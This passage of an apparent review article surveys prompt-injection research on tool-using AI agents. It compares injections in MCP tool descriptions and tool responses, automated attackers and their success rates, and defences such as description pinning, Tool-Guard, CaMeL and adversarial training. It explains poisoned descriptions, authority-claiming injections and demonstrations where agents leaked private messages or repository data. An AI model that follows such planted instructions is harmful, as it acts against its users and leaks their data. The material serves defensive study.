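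Even so, each malicious tool cost about three cents and took less than 200 seconds to generate on average, so an attacker could keep trying after many failures. Attacks that tried to make the agent call tools with wrong arguments worked better than those that tried to make it misread results. MCP-Scan flagged about 11% of AutoMalTool's descriptions, although it had caught 86% of the attacks in Xing and colleagues' fixed collection.

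### Newer attackers and current models

Attackers in 2026 increasingly reuse what they learn from one target on the next. GCG, TAP and PAIR begin each search from scratch. Wang and colleagues built PIMiner, which records what worked in earlier attacks as a library of written strategies and selects the most relevant ones for each new case. On InjecAgent, it broke every test case on GPT-5-nano within ten attempts, compared with 8% for TAP and 1% for PAIR. (The figures for TAP and PAIR come from an earlier study, so the conditions may not match exactly.)

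Other teams train the attacker model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for injections that work. *GPT-Red* describes an attacker that OpenAI trained alongside models learning to resist it. In a copy of a public injection challenge, the attacker broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human attackers did so in 13%. It also developed attacks on a simulated vending-machine agent and then used them on the real one in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

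Outside OpenAI, researchers found that this kind of training can fail completely on resistant models, because an attacker that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give a formula for the problem. If each injection succeeds with probability s, a group of K attempts at the same case is informative only if it contains both a success and a failure, which has probability

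1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With eight attempts and s = 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups are informative. With s = 20%, about 83% are.

Training a small attacker model directly against GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra produced no successes. Yin and colleagues therefore trained it against a weaker target first and moved it to a harder one only once it sometimes succeeded there. On AgentDyn, a set of 560 injection cases, the final attacker succeeded in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra within ten attempts. Leaving out the intermediate target reduced the success rate against Terra to 1.6%.

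The trained attacker also worked on models it hadn't been trained against, including GPT-6 Luna. This is consistent with the poor transfer of GCG's injections, because a trained attacker writes new text for every case, whereas the GCG test reused the same strings.

*AutoDojo* takes a third approach, in which a language model keeps revising injections without training. With no defence, it succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the best of four earlier methods given the same number of runs.

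In November 2026, Damianakis and Psounis compared several of these attackers with their own, AutoPI, which also needs no training. The table compares some of their results with those from the original studies. A case counts as broken if any permitted attempt succeeds.

| Attacker | Target | Test | Attempts per case | Cases broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIMiner | GPT-5.1 | AgentDojo, 30 cases | 10 | 53.3% |
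| PIMiner | Claude Opus 4.5 | AgentDojo, 30 cases | 10 | 3.3% |
| Yin and colleagues' attacker | GPT-5.6 Terra | AgentDyn | 10 | 45.0% |
| Yin and colleagues' attacker | GPT-6 Luna | AgentDyn | 10 | 47.3% |
| Yin and colleagues' attacker | Qwen3.6-35B | AgentDojo, 949 cases | 41 | 84.1% |
| Yin and colleagues' attacker | Claude Haiku 5.5 | AgentDojo, 97 cases | 100 | 5.2% |
| AutoPI | Qwen3.6-35B | AgentDojo, 948 cases | Up to 601 | 68.2% |
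| AutoPI | Claude Haiku 5.5 | AgentDojo, 97 cases | Up to 601 | 6.2% |

The target model mattered more than the choice of attacker. AgentDojo's fixed message succeeded in four of the 97 cases on Claude Haiku 5.5, and hundreds of optimised attempts per case raised that only to six. On Qwen3.6-35B, optimisation raised the success rate from 10.4% to between about 43% and 84%, depending on the attacker and search method.

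Training on an attacker's output seems to be one way to get this resistance. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's injections, and the model then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. However, that category may not include text planted in tool responses, and Terra's results show that GPT-5.6 models can still be vulnerable to a different attacker.

Training against a single attacker could also leave gaps, because attackers that aim only for a high success rate tend to produce similar injections. More than 99% of the successful injections from Yin and colleagues' attacker on Qwen3.6-35B contained some claim to authority. Damianakis and Psounis sorted injections into 34 techniques and found that this attacker succeeded with 21 of them. A broader AutoPI search broke about half as many cases but succeeded with 31 techniques.

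Neither the high nor the low rates estimate everyday risk. The attackers in these tests knew the user's task and could retry the same case after each failure, which real attackers can rarely do. Damianakis and Psounis also left out the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because hundreds of attempts per case with four attackers would have cost too much.

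## 2026: the same injection placed in a description and in a response

An attacker who runs a tool can put an injection in the tool's description or in its responses. In May 2026, Sakib and colleagues published a comparison of the same wording in both places. The injection worked far better in descriptions on some models and far better in responses on others.

### Why the wording has to stay the same

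Most earlier studies used one set of attacks for tool descriptions and another for tool responses. If one set succeeds more often, the reason could be either where the attacks were placed or how they were worded.

In *Same Payload, Different Channel* (June 2026), Syed and Yasaei tested 50 attacks in tool descriptions and 24 in tool responses on ten open models. The description attacks succeeded more often on nine of the ten, and they conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and responses as data. They describe the injected text as the same in both places, but their examples differ. The description attack changes the recipient of an email the user wanted to send, while the response attack tells the agent to drop the user's task and do something else. The study's carefully matched pairs compare tool text with the user's own message, not descriptions with responses.

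Sakib and colleagues tested some of the same models with one text in both places, and the order reversed:

| Model | Different texts: description | Different texts: response | Same text: description | Same text: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 33% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 62% | 8% | 31% | 42% |

The two studies also used different tasks, so wording may not explain all of the disagreement.

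Sakib and colleagues built their test on AgentDojo. For each combination of a user task and an attacker's goal, they ran the agent twice. In one run they added the injected text to the end of a tool's response, and in the other they put the same text, byte for byte, in that tool's description. For example, a harmless injection would tell the agent to create an event called "marmalade". This text would follow the list of appointments returned by a calendar tool in one run and appear in that tool's description in the other. AgentDojo's code judged both runs by the same rule. The study covered 13 models, all four AgentDojo applications and 6,830 runs.

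### Models that change order

These are the results for eight of the models, averaged over the four applications:

| Model | ASR in responses | ASR in descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |

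Which placement is more dangerous depends on the model. Across all 13 models, the attack succeeded 37.5% of the time in responses and 31.5% in descriptions, a small gap compared with those for individual models. The largest differences in each direction were on the Slack tasks, where moving the injection from responses to descriptions cut its success rate on GPT-4.1 from 96% to 4% and raised it on Gemini-3-Flash from 20% to 98%. In about half of the successful description attacks on Gemini-3-Flash, the agent also finished the user's task.

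To a developer choosing between GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash would appear much safer on a benchmark that places injections only in tool responses (8.8% against 54.9%), but much less safe on one that places them only in tool descriptions (74.6% against 6.8%). This change in the models' order when the injection moves is a ranking inversion.

The thirteen models form 78 pairs, and 35 of those pairs change order between the response ranking and the description ranking. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs, or 39, would change order. A model's rank on responses was therefore almost no guide to its rank on descriptions. Not every reversal would recur if the study were repeated, because some pairs were nearly tied (Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small were 0.2 points apart on responses). Gemini-3-Flash is in 11 of the 35 reversed pairs, but with both it and GPT-5.4 excluded,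 19 of the remaining 55 pairs still change order.

Sakib and colleagues also estimate that placement alone explains 0.0% of the variation between runs, the model alone explains 6.5%, and the combination of model and placement explains 16.7%. The success rates in their appendix imply that the 16.7% includes the 6.5%, which would leave about 10% for the interaction, still far more than placement explains alone.

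### What an average hides

Which of GPT-4.1 and Mistral Small is safer depends on whether an attacker can write the tool's description or its response. Averaging the rates for the two places, as SafeMCP's main results do, would make the models look about equally safe, at 30.9% for GPT-4.1 and 32.9% for Mistral Small.

If a company wrote all of its agent's tools itself and the agent reads email from strangers, only the response figures matter, and GPT-4.1 is the riskier choice (54.9% against 32.1%). If the threat is a third-party weather tool that the agent loads but rarely calls, the description figures matter more, and GPT-4.1 is much safer (6.8% against 33.7%). An attacker whose tool the agent does call can put the injection in either place and will presumably choose whichever works better, so GPT-4.1's resistance to poisoned descriptions helps little in that case.

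For this last case, Sakib and colleagues propose reporting the higher of the two rates, which they call the adaptive attack rate (AAR):

AAR = max(ASR in responses, ASR in descriptions)

They calculate this rate separately for each model in each application. It averages 46.5%, 9.1 points above the rate for responses alone (the figures are rounded).

### How far the finding goes

Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of that 9.1-point increase, which falls to 2.1 points without them. For the median model, testing only responses would have understated the AAR by 1.4 points. For five models, it would not have understated the AAR, because responses were more vulnerable than descriptions in every application. A tester couldn't have known that without testing both.

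The paper gives a 95% interval of 4.4 to 14.3 points for the average increase and a very small p-value. Neither is strong evidence that the increase is real, because the higher of two rates can never be below either one. Choosing the higher rate after seeing the results also inflates the increase somewhat through chance, especially where there were few runs. The percentages and the total number of runs imply that five models faced 403 combinations of tasks and the other eight only 175, including 25 in Slack, so the rankings compare some models on different sets of tasks. These problems don't cast doubt on the largest gaps, such as GPT-4.1's fall from 24 successes out of 25 in Slack to one.

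The study mostly used one kind of injected text, which presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete first and stated when that step applied. InjecAgent's texts had no such condition, and they almost never worked when Wang and colleagues moved them into descriptions for MCPTox. Different wording might therefore change whether injection works better in the description or the response on the same model.

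An attacker who can put the injection in either the description or the response still has to find out which is weaker. Trying five random combinations in each place first gave an average success rate of 44.1%, close to the maximum of 46.5%. Always using the response gave 37.5%. Guessing the weaker place from other results for the same model family gave 41.7%, but the interval for the gain from such predictions on new tasks includes zero. Guessing without any results from the target's family gave only 30.5%.

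Sakib and colleagues repeated the comparison outside AgentDojo, with four models and four simple scenarios such as redirecting a payment. Gemini-3-Flash always followed the injection when it was in a description and never when it was in a response. GPT-4.1 always followed it in a response and followed it half the time in a description. These differences are in the same direction as in the main study. The researchers ran each test five times with the models' randomness turned off, so the repeats add little information and each figure effectively comes from four scenarios.

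### Defences that cover one place

Many defences against injection work only on tool responses. One repeats the user's request after each response, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. Another, known as spotlighting, puts markers around untrusted text. Sakib and colleagues tested both on three models in AgentDojo's banking tasks, together with a filter that examines the tool definitions before they reach the agent's model. These success rates are for attacks with each defence in place:

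| Defence | ASR in responses | ASR in descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request | 10.6% | 54.8% |
| Marking off untrusted text | 17.9% | 54.1% |
| Filtering tools | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The first two defenses do nothing to descriptions and, unsurprisingly, left them exposed. A developer who tested these defenses only on responses could easily conclude that the agent was fairly safe.

The filter stopped both kinds of attack almost completely, but it cut the agents' success rate on users' tasks from 64.6% to 27.1%. It presumably removed tools that the agents needed, which may also explain some of its apparent security.

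The paper doesn't name the three models, and they may not be typical. In the banking tasks, the 13 undefended models followed injected descriptions 36% of the time on average. Either the three were easier than most to attack through descriptions, or the first two defences made them easier to attack.

### Why models might differ

Training may explain why GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash resist injections in tool responses so much better than injections in tool descriptions. The best-known benchmarks put their attacks in responses, so developers had a reason to train against those. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary training conversations reinforce the instruction hierarchy that developers teach deliberately, because models nearly always follow the system prompt in those conversations. Tool descriptions usually arrive alongside the system prompt, so a model could learn to resist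 injections in responses without getting better at resisting them in descriptions.

*TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) tested part of this explanation by training a small model to keep its correct answers to maths problems when an attacker tried to change them in a follow-up message. On six versions saved during training, the attacks succeeded 18% of the time in follow-up messages and 53% of the time when the same text arrived as a retrieved document. The resistance learned for follow-up messages didn't fully carry over to retrieved documents.

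Some of that difference existed before training. On the original model, injected instructions worked 70% of the time in follow-up messages and between 92% and 96% in documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents. Training on both documents and tool outputs lowered the average success rate across all four channels to 13.9%. The experiment didn't include tool descriptions, and the training data for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash is private, so the explanation is plausible for those two models but untested on them. It also doesn't fit Qwen3.5-Flash, a newer model that followed injected responses about 49% of the time, slightly more often than Qwen3-32B.

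A simpler possibility is that some agents never called the tool and so never read the injected response. Sakib and colleagues don't report how often that happened. This can't explain GPT-4.1, which was more vulnerable to responses than to descriptions, and it doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.4 either. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted only runs in which the agent had read the injected text, and GPT-5.4 still followed injected tool responses 0.3% of the time on tasks built from AgentDojo.

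Guo and colleagues also compared injection locations in a set of coding tasks. For five of seven attacker goals, GPT-5.4 followed an instruction in a tool's description at least 97% of the time. It followed the same instruction in a data file, which reaches the model as a tool response, between 2% and 30% of the time, depending on the goal. The rate also varied with the type of file, so a single figure for tool responses can be misleading. For the two goals with the highest rates in data files, 30% and 28%, the rates were 86% and 79% when the instruction was in the project's README, which normally contains instructions for developers.

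In the same study, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed instructions injected into files, messages and other data at most 2.6% of the time. The paper gives no results for tool descriptions on these three models, and GPT-5.4's results show that a low rate for responses doesn't imply a low rate for descriptions.

Reading order might also matter, but the evidence is mixed. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that injections succeeded more often when the agent met them early in a task. In 1,440 runs, Guo and colleagues varied the order in which GPT-5.4 read four sources and found no clear effect, with success rates between 3.5% and 6.8%. Both studies found that injections tend to work better near the end of a response. Every model reads a tool's description before its response, so order could explain the opposite results for GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash only if it affects the two models differently.

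Syed and Yasaei tested two further explanations for why injected descriptions work. When they moved the injected instruction from tool text to the system message, the attack's success rate rose from about 41% to 49.7% on models built for agent use and to 56.5% on general models. Tool text therefore seems to carry somewhat less authority than the system message. They also presented the poisoned description as a catalogue entry for a tool the agent couldn't call. The success rate fell from 53.3% to 25.5% on the agent models and from 46.1% to 26.3% on the general ones. Much of a description's influence therefore came from being attached to a tool the agent could call. Neither result explains why GPT-4.1 mostly ignores injected descriptions while Gemini-3-Flash follows them.

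Models may also learn to recognise attacks in one place but miss them in another. Syed and Yasaei trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B to tell malicious user messages from harmless ones. At the deepest layer they tested, it was right 95% of the time on user messages but 50% of the time on tool descriptions, no better than guessing. They didn't test it on tool responses.

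## 2025 to 2026: defences that limit what injected text can do

A detector helps only if it recognises an attack, and an attacker can keep rewording the attack until the detector misses it. Since 2025 researchers have also built defences that don't depend on recognising attacks. Some control which tool descriptions reach the model, and others restrict what an agent can do after it reads planted text. Most protect against injection through either tool descriptions or tool responses, but not both.

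Suppose a user asks an agent to find a free hour on May 15 and book a dentist's appointment. The agent has a calendar tool from a trusted server and a weather tool from an unknown one. In the first attack, the weather tool's description includes an instruction to put "marmalade" in the title of every calendar event. In the second, both tool descriptions are clean, but an outsider has sent the user an invitation for May 15 that contains an instruction to create an extra event called "marmalade". The agent reads the invitation when the calendar tool returns the day's events.

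| Defence | Poisoned description | Poisoned response |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Works if the user notices the instruction | No protection |
| Descriptions written from code | Removes the instruction | No protection |
| Isolated planning | Should reject the altered title | Might reject the extra event (untested) |
| Separating control from data | No protection | Prevents the extra event |
| Training the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

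### Pinning and approving descriptions

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) introduced mcp-context-protector, a program that sits between the host and an MCP server. When a user installs a server, the program blocks all the server's tools and withholds their descriptions from the host. The user reads the descriptions in a separate window and approves them, and the program saves the approved text. If the server later changes a tool's description or parameters, the program blocks that tool until the user approves the new version. If the server's general instructions change, the program blocks the whole server.

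This stops rug pulls. If the "marmalade" instruction first appears a week after installation, it can't reach the model without a second review. But if it was there from the start and the user missed it, the program treats the poisoned text as the approved version.

Approval therefore depends on what the user can see and understand. Chang and colleagues note that a review screen may not show everything the model receives, and that a reviewer may be unable to read an encoded or foreign-language instruction that the model can interpret. To counter one such trick, the program makes visible the control characters that can hide text in a terminal.

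Trail of Bits published no attack success rates or task completion figures for the program. The main drawback is that it demands the user's attention. Some servers change often, and the company warns that people who see too many alerts may miss a malicious change or stop using the program. The company suggests that organisations with such servers have security engineers review changes centrally.

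Pinning doesn't protect tool responses, because they are supposed to change. The program can pass responses to an optional detector, but it doesn't see the full conversation, so it can't compare a tool call with the user's request.

### What MCP requires

MCP's 2025 specification requires the user's consent before a tool runs. It also recommends that clients show users the arguments of a call before sending it, so a user who read them would see the title "Dentist marmalade".

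*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, quotes the acknowledgement in MCP's documentation that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The agency found that some applications don't support recording approvals, and that a server the user already trusts can often gain new abilities or access to more data without another approval.

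According to the blog post *Tool Description Poisoning and the Isolated Planning Defence*, the specification didn't yet include a way to pin or sign tool descriptions in mid-2026. Trail of Bits describes a proposed extension, ETDI, that would add signatures, but both server and application developers would have to change their software to use it.

### Writing the description from the code

A client could also discard the outsider's description of a tool and write its own. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate the new description from the tool's source code in three stages.

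The system first finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, and keeps only the code that function can reach. Many servers share code between tools, which can make a tool look more capable than it is. In one example, a search tool for research papers used a shared function that could filter by year, but the tool never passed it a year. A description based on all the code would have listed a year filter that didn't work.

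An attacker could try to plant text in the code instead of the description, so the system first deletes comments, shortens long names to 20 characters and removes promotional words such as "best". A model then writes a description from the remaining code.

Finally, the system turns each claim it can test into a small task and runs it. The model's first draft for a spreadsheet tool included the claim that the tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test run produced an error, so the system removed the claim.

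The weather tool's code fetches a forecast and doesn't handle calendar titles, so the new description wouldn't mention "marmalade". The invitation would still reach the agent, because the calendar tool's description was already accurate.

This defence increased the number of tasks that agents completed, which is unusual. On 208 tasks with 52 real tools, an agent succeeded 84.1% of the time with the original descriptions and 87.7% with the rewritten ones, averaged over the four models that did the rewriting. Much of the gain probably came from fixing poor descriptions, since seven of the originals didn't explain the tool's arguments at all and 19 gave only minimal information. Gemini 3 Flash took 26 seconds to write each new description, at a cost of 1.3 cents.

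The evidence on security is more limited. Ye, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the planted instructions or misleading terms from seven published poisoned tools appeared in the new descriptions. None did, but they checked only the text and did not measure how often an agent was hijacked.

They also let an attacking model fill the code's function and variable names with flattering words. Across 15 rounds, agents picked the altered tool over the original between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where an even choice would give 50%. The rate didn't rise steadily, but an attacker needs only one set of names that works. With only 12 tools and about 48 tasks in each round, the 67.4% could be due to chance.

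The method requires source code, currently in Python or TypeScript, and assumes that the code isn't malicious. These requirements exclude servers that run on someone else's machine, where a user can't check which code is running. Ye, Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 servers at random and dropped eight because they were remote or needed a paid account.

### Planning with tools kept apart

Removing suspicious tools can leave an agent unable to do its job. The filter tested by Sakib and colleagues cut the share of tasks completed by more than half. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Tool-Guard, which keeps every tool available but stops one tool's description from influencing the use of another.

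Tool-Guard divides the tools into an "influenced" list, which starts empty, and a list of all the others. At each step, it asks the planning model for two possible next actions, each based on the conversation so far, m, and the descriptions in one list:

a = plan(m, descriptions of influenced tools)

b = plan(m, descriptions of other tools)

The model can also answer that no tool in the list is suitable, and usually only one list produces a call. Before that call runs, a language model makes two checks. The alignment check compares the call with the user's request and the calls already made. The suspicion check looks for the source of each argument in the request or in earlier tool responses. Neither check includes the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description can't directly influence the checker.

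If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves that call's tool to the influenced list and plans again. It allows up to three attempts at a call.

In the dentist example, the weather tool's description leads the model to propose an event called "Dentist marmalade". The suspicion check finds no source for "marmalade" and rejects the call. The system then moves the calendar tool to the influenced list, and on the next attempt the model plans the calendar call without seeing the weather tool's description. The model should now call the event "Dentist", without the system having to identify the weather tool as the malicious one.

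A poisoned response would be harder to stop. Once the agent has read the invitation, "marmalade" has a source in an earlier tool response, so the suspicion check might accept it. The alignment check could still reject an event the user didn't ask for. But the invitation would remain in the conversation when the model planned again, because isolation applies only to descriptions. Shi, Wang and colleagues didn't test attacks in responses.

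Tool-Guard was tested on AgentDojo with nearly half of the tools in each application poisoned. The poisoned tools were rarely used, and the attacks tried to trigger sensitive tools, such as those that send money. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded on 10 of 97 tasks (10.3%) without a defence and on none with Tool-Guard. Over five repeats with Tool-Guard, the average attack success rate was 0.8% on GPT-4o-mini, 1.5% on GPT-4o and 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

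A further test on GPT-4o separated the effects of the checks from those of isolation:

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tool-Guard | 72.2% | 58.8% | 2.1% |
| Checks only | 55.7% | 26.8% | 2.1% |
| Checks, with influenced tools hidden | 62.9% | 41.2% | 3.1% |

The checks alone stopped as many attacks as the full system. Isolation helped by letting the agent continue its task after a rejected call, instead of losing access to a tool it needed. GPT-4o averaged 69.1% over the five repeats without an attack, about the same as Debenedetti and colleagues' original 69.0% with no defence.

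With Tool-Guard, the agent also used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. In the banking tasks without an attack, the average time rose from 4.0 to 14.8 seconds.

Shi, Wang and colleagues also used PAIR and TAP to optimise poisoned descriptions against Tool-Guard, assuming the attacker knew how it worked. PAIR raised the success rate on GPT-4o-mini to 15.5% without the defence and 2.1% with it, while TAP reached 13.4% without it and zero with it. They argue that attackers face a trade-off, because a description has to be explicit to change the plan but subtle to get an action past the checks. The success rates were low even without the defence, so a stronger attack on a more easily influenced model would test that argument better.

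### Separating control from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and co-authors, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that decides on the agent's actions before the agent reads any tool responses. CaMeL divides the work between two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that executes code.

The planning model reads the user's request and the tool definitions and writes the whole task as a short program. For the dentist's appointment, the program would fetch the events for May 15, find a free hour and create one event called "Dentist". When the program requires information from untrusted text, a second model, which can't call tools, reads the text and returns values in a fixed format, such as a list of start and end times.

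The interpreter then runs the program. It tracks where every value came from and who may see it, and checks policies before each tool call. One policy might prevent the agent from sending a private file to an address it found in an email unless the user agrees.

The invitation can't create a second event because the program has no step for one. It could still make the second model misreport which hours are free. SafeMCP's active defence also has a second model read the responses first, but the agent then plans from that model's summary. An instruction that remains in the summary can therefore still change the plan.

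CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. If the interpreter works correctly and the policies are right, no wording can make the agent take an action that the program and policies don't allow, so its security doesn't depend on a low success rate against a particular set of attacks. The guarantee doesn't cover false information in an answer. For example, an injection could change the starting time in a summary of a workshop without causing the agent to take a forbidden action.

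The design also doesn't protect against poisoned descriptions, because the planning model has to read them to know what the tools do. The weather tool's instruction could lead the model to write "Dentist marmalade" into the program itself.

Other systems that limit tool calls have a similar weakness. Shi, Wang and colleagues tested Progent and DRIFT, which generate policies to restrict an agent's calls. They wrote some of their poisoned descriptions to mislead the part of each system that generates the policies. Both defences reduced the attack's success, but it remained fairly high. Progent took about 1.2 times as long as an undefended agent, and DRIFT about 7.3 times as long.

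Chang and colleagues identify further gaps in defences that restrict information by its source. The attacker may be a co-worker whose email the system trusts, or the system may have mislabelled a source. An injection can also save a rule to the agent's memory, which the agent may treat as trusted in a later session. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A separate defence that controls what an agent may write to its memory would help.

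### Asking for permission

A simpler way to limit an agent is to make it ask for approval before it does anything risky. Google includes a confirmation step among its protections for Gemini, along with classifiers and the removal of suspicious links. *Tool Description Poisoning and the Isolated Planning Defence* describes a similar rule in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Codex CLI always requires approval for an MCP call if the server has labelled the tool as destructive, whatever the user's other settings.

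A malicious server could leave that label off its own tools. But many poisoned descriptions work by getting the agent to misuse a trusted tool, which is more likely to carry an accurate label. The user would then see the call before it ran, wherever the injection came from.

Permission dialogs work only if people read them, as the attacks on Cursor in 2025 showed. Codex CLI also restricts network access by default, which doesn't depend on anyone's attention. If injected text persuades an agent to send a file to an unknown address, the attempt fails if the sandbox blocks the connection. Network restrictions don't prevent the "Dentist marmalade" case, because the agent is supposed to have access to the calendar.

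### Training models to rank instructions by source

The defences described so far leave the model unchanged, but developers also train models to follow the instruction hierarchy. The training examples include tool responses with planted instructions, and the correct behaviour is to carry on with the user's request. Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned Gemini on realistic tasks of this kind, using an automated attacker to write the injections.

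SecurityWeek reported that, in one email test, this training and other changes between versions reduced the success rate of the TAP attack from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. Google doesn't claim that the training prevents every attack.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *CoER* how much the choice of training attacks matters. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, together with an attacker that could revise its injections during a task. First, the attacker learned from examples of successful attacks. The two models then trained against each other and against earlier versions of each other. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the defender on runs in which larger models had completed their tasks safely under attack.

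During the second stage, the defender received these rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Task completed, attack failed | +1.0 |
| Task not completed, attack failed | −0.2 |
| Attack succeeded | −1.0 |

An agent that refused every task would be safe but would score −0.2 each time. If it instead attempts a task and either completes it safely, with probability p, or falls for the attack, its average reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is higher than −0.2 whenever p is above 40%, so the rewards discourage the agent from avoiding attacks by giving up.

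These are the results on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, with all injections in tool responses:

| Training | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive attacks | Tasks completed safely, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Against fixed attacks | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Against an attacker that also learns | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| All three stages | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

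Training against fixed attacks cut their success by more than half, but the success of adaptive attacks by only a quarter. The largest improvement came from the final training stage, so copying stronger models' behaviour may account for much of the model's resistance. The training didn't make the model less useful. When not under attack, it completed 80.5% of tasks, up from 77.9% before training.

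The adaptive attacker in this comparison could revise its injections but couldn't retrain against the finished model. An attacker able to retrain might succeed more than 0.2% of the time.

Training a model against injections in tool responses may also do little to stop injections in tool descriptions, as GPT-5.4's results suggested. A model can learn to treat the text of an email purely as information, but it has to let a tool's description guide its actions to use the tool. Ye, Zhang and colleagues note that ToolHijacker's descriptions defeated StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train models to ignore instructions in untrusted text.

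### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish injection results in system cards, documents that describe a model's safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

The table shows other results from 2026. Digital Applied (2026) reported the coding test results, VentureBeat reported the browser test results, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported the results for OpenAI's models. Both companies have since released newer models.

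| Model | Where or how the test took place | ASR | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding tasks, adaptive attacker | 0.41% | 200 per scenario |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding tasks, adaptive attacker | 2.09% | 200 per scenario |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 browser environments, adaptive attacker, before extra safeguards | 31.5% | Rate per attempt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Content that an agent reads through its tools | 3.77% | Average rate per attempt |
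| GPT-5.6 Terra | Content that an agent reads through its tools | 3.32% | Average rate per attempt |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Content that an agent reads through its tools | 2.94% | Average rate per attempt |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because the attackers and tasks differed. Opus 4.8's two results show how much the setting matters, even for a single model.

The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

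1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten attempts at Sol's 3.77% rate would succeed at least once 32% of the time. If Fable 5's 0.41% is also a rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 56%. Real attempts aren't independent, and Hofer and colleagues found that GPT-5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks, so the risk could be much higher on some tasks and close to zero on others.

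OpenAI's test covers instructions in emails, webpages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses. That list doesn't include tool descriptions, so a low rate doesn't show that a model is safe to use with an unknown MCP server.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result of any model up to June 2026 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described it as more resistant to injection but gave no figure, according to VentureBeat.

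### Cases outside the laboratory

Researchers have shown that injection works on products people use, but through demonstrations rather than attacks with victims. In 2025 Invariant Labs connected an agent to a WhatsApp server and a malicious server, whose tool description made the agent reveal the user's messages. According to the NSA, the malicious server used a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use. Pinning would have blocked the switch until the user approved the new text.

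Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through a tool response the same year, using the GitHub MCP server. An attacker posts an issue containing an instruction in a public repository, and the user's agent reads it while looking through open issues. The agent then copies information from the user's private repositories into a public one. The NSA attributes the problem to the server's broad access, since users gave it permission for all of their repositories at once. An agent with access only to the public repository could not have leaked private data from the others.

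In September 2025 Koi Security reported that a new version of postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, secretly copied each message to an outside address. The attack reached real users without any prompt injection. The malicious part was in the server's code, so neither pinning the tool description nor training the agent to ignore planted instructions would have helped. TRUSTDESC assumes that other security software will catch this kind of attack.

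Some tool descriptions influence models in a way that looks more like marketing than an attack. Ye, Zhang and colleagues describe a real search tool whose description praises its quality and strongly encourages models to use it for any question about code. A model may then choose it even when the user has asked for a competing tool by name.

### Will better training be enough?

The case for relying on training has strengthened since 2024. Damianakis and Psounis's optimised attacks rarely worked on Claude Haiku 5.5, and CoER reduced a small model's failures to a fraction of a percent without reducing its usefulness. Training can also teach a model to make judgements that are hard to write as rules. For example, CaMeL's planning model would have difficulty if a user asked the agent to carry out a document's instructions, because it has to write its program before the agent reads the document.

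Ye, Zhang and colleagues point out that it is hard to write accurate security policies for agents that use many different tools. Tightening a policy can block useful work, while loosening it can let some attacks through. Chang and colleagues add that when an attack comes from a trusted source, something still has to judge whether the instruction is legitimate.

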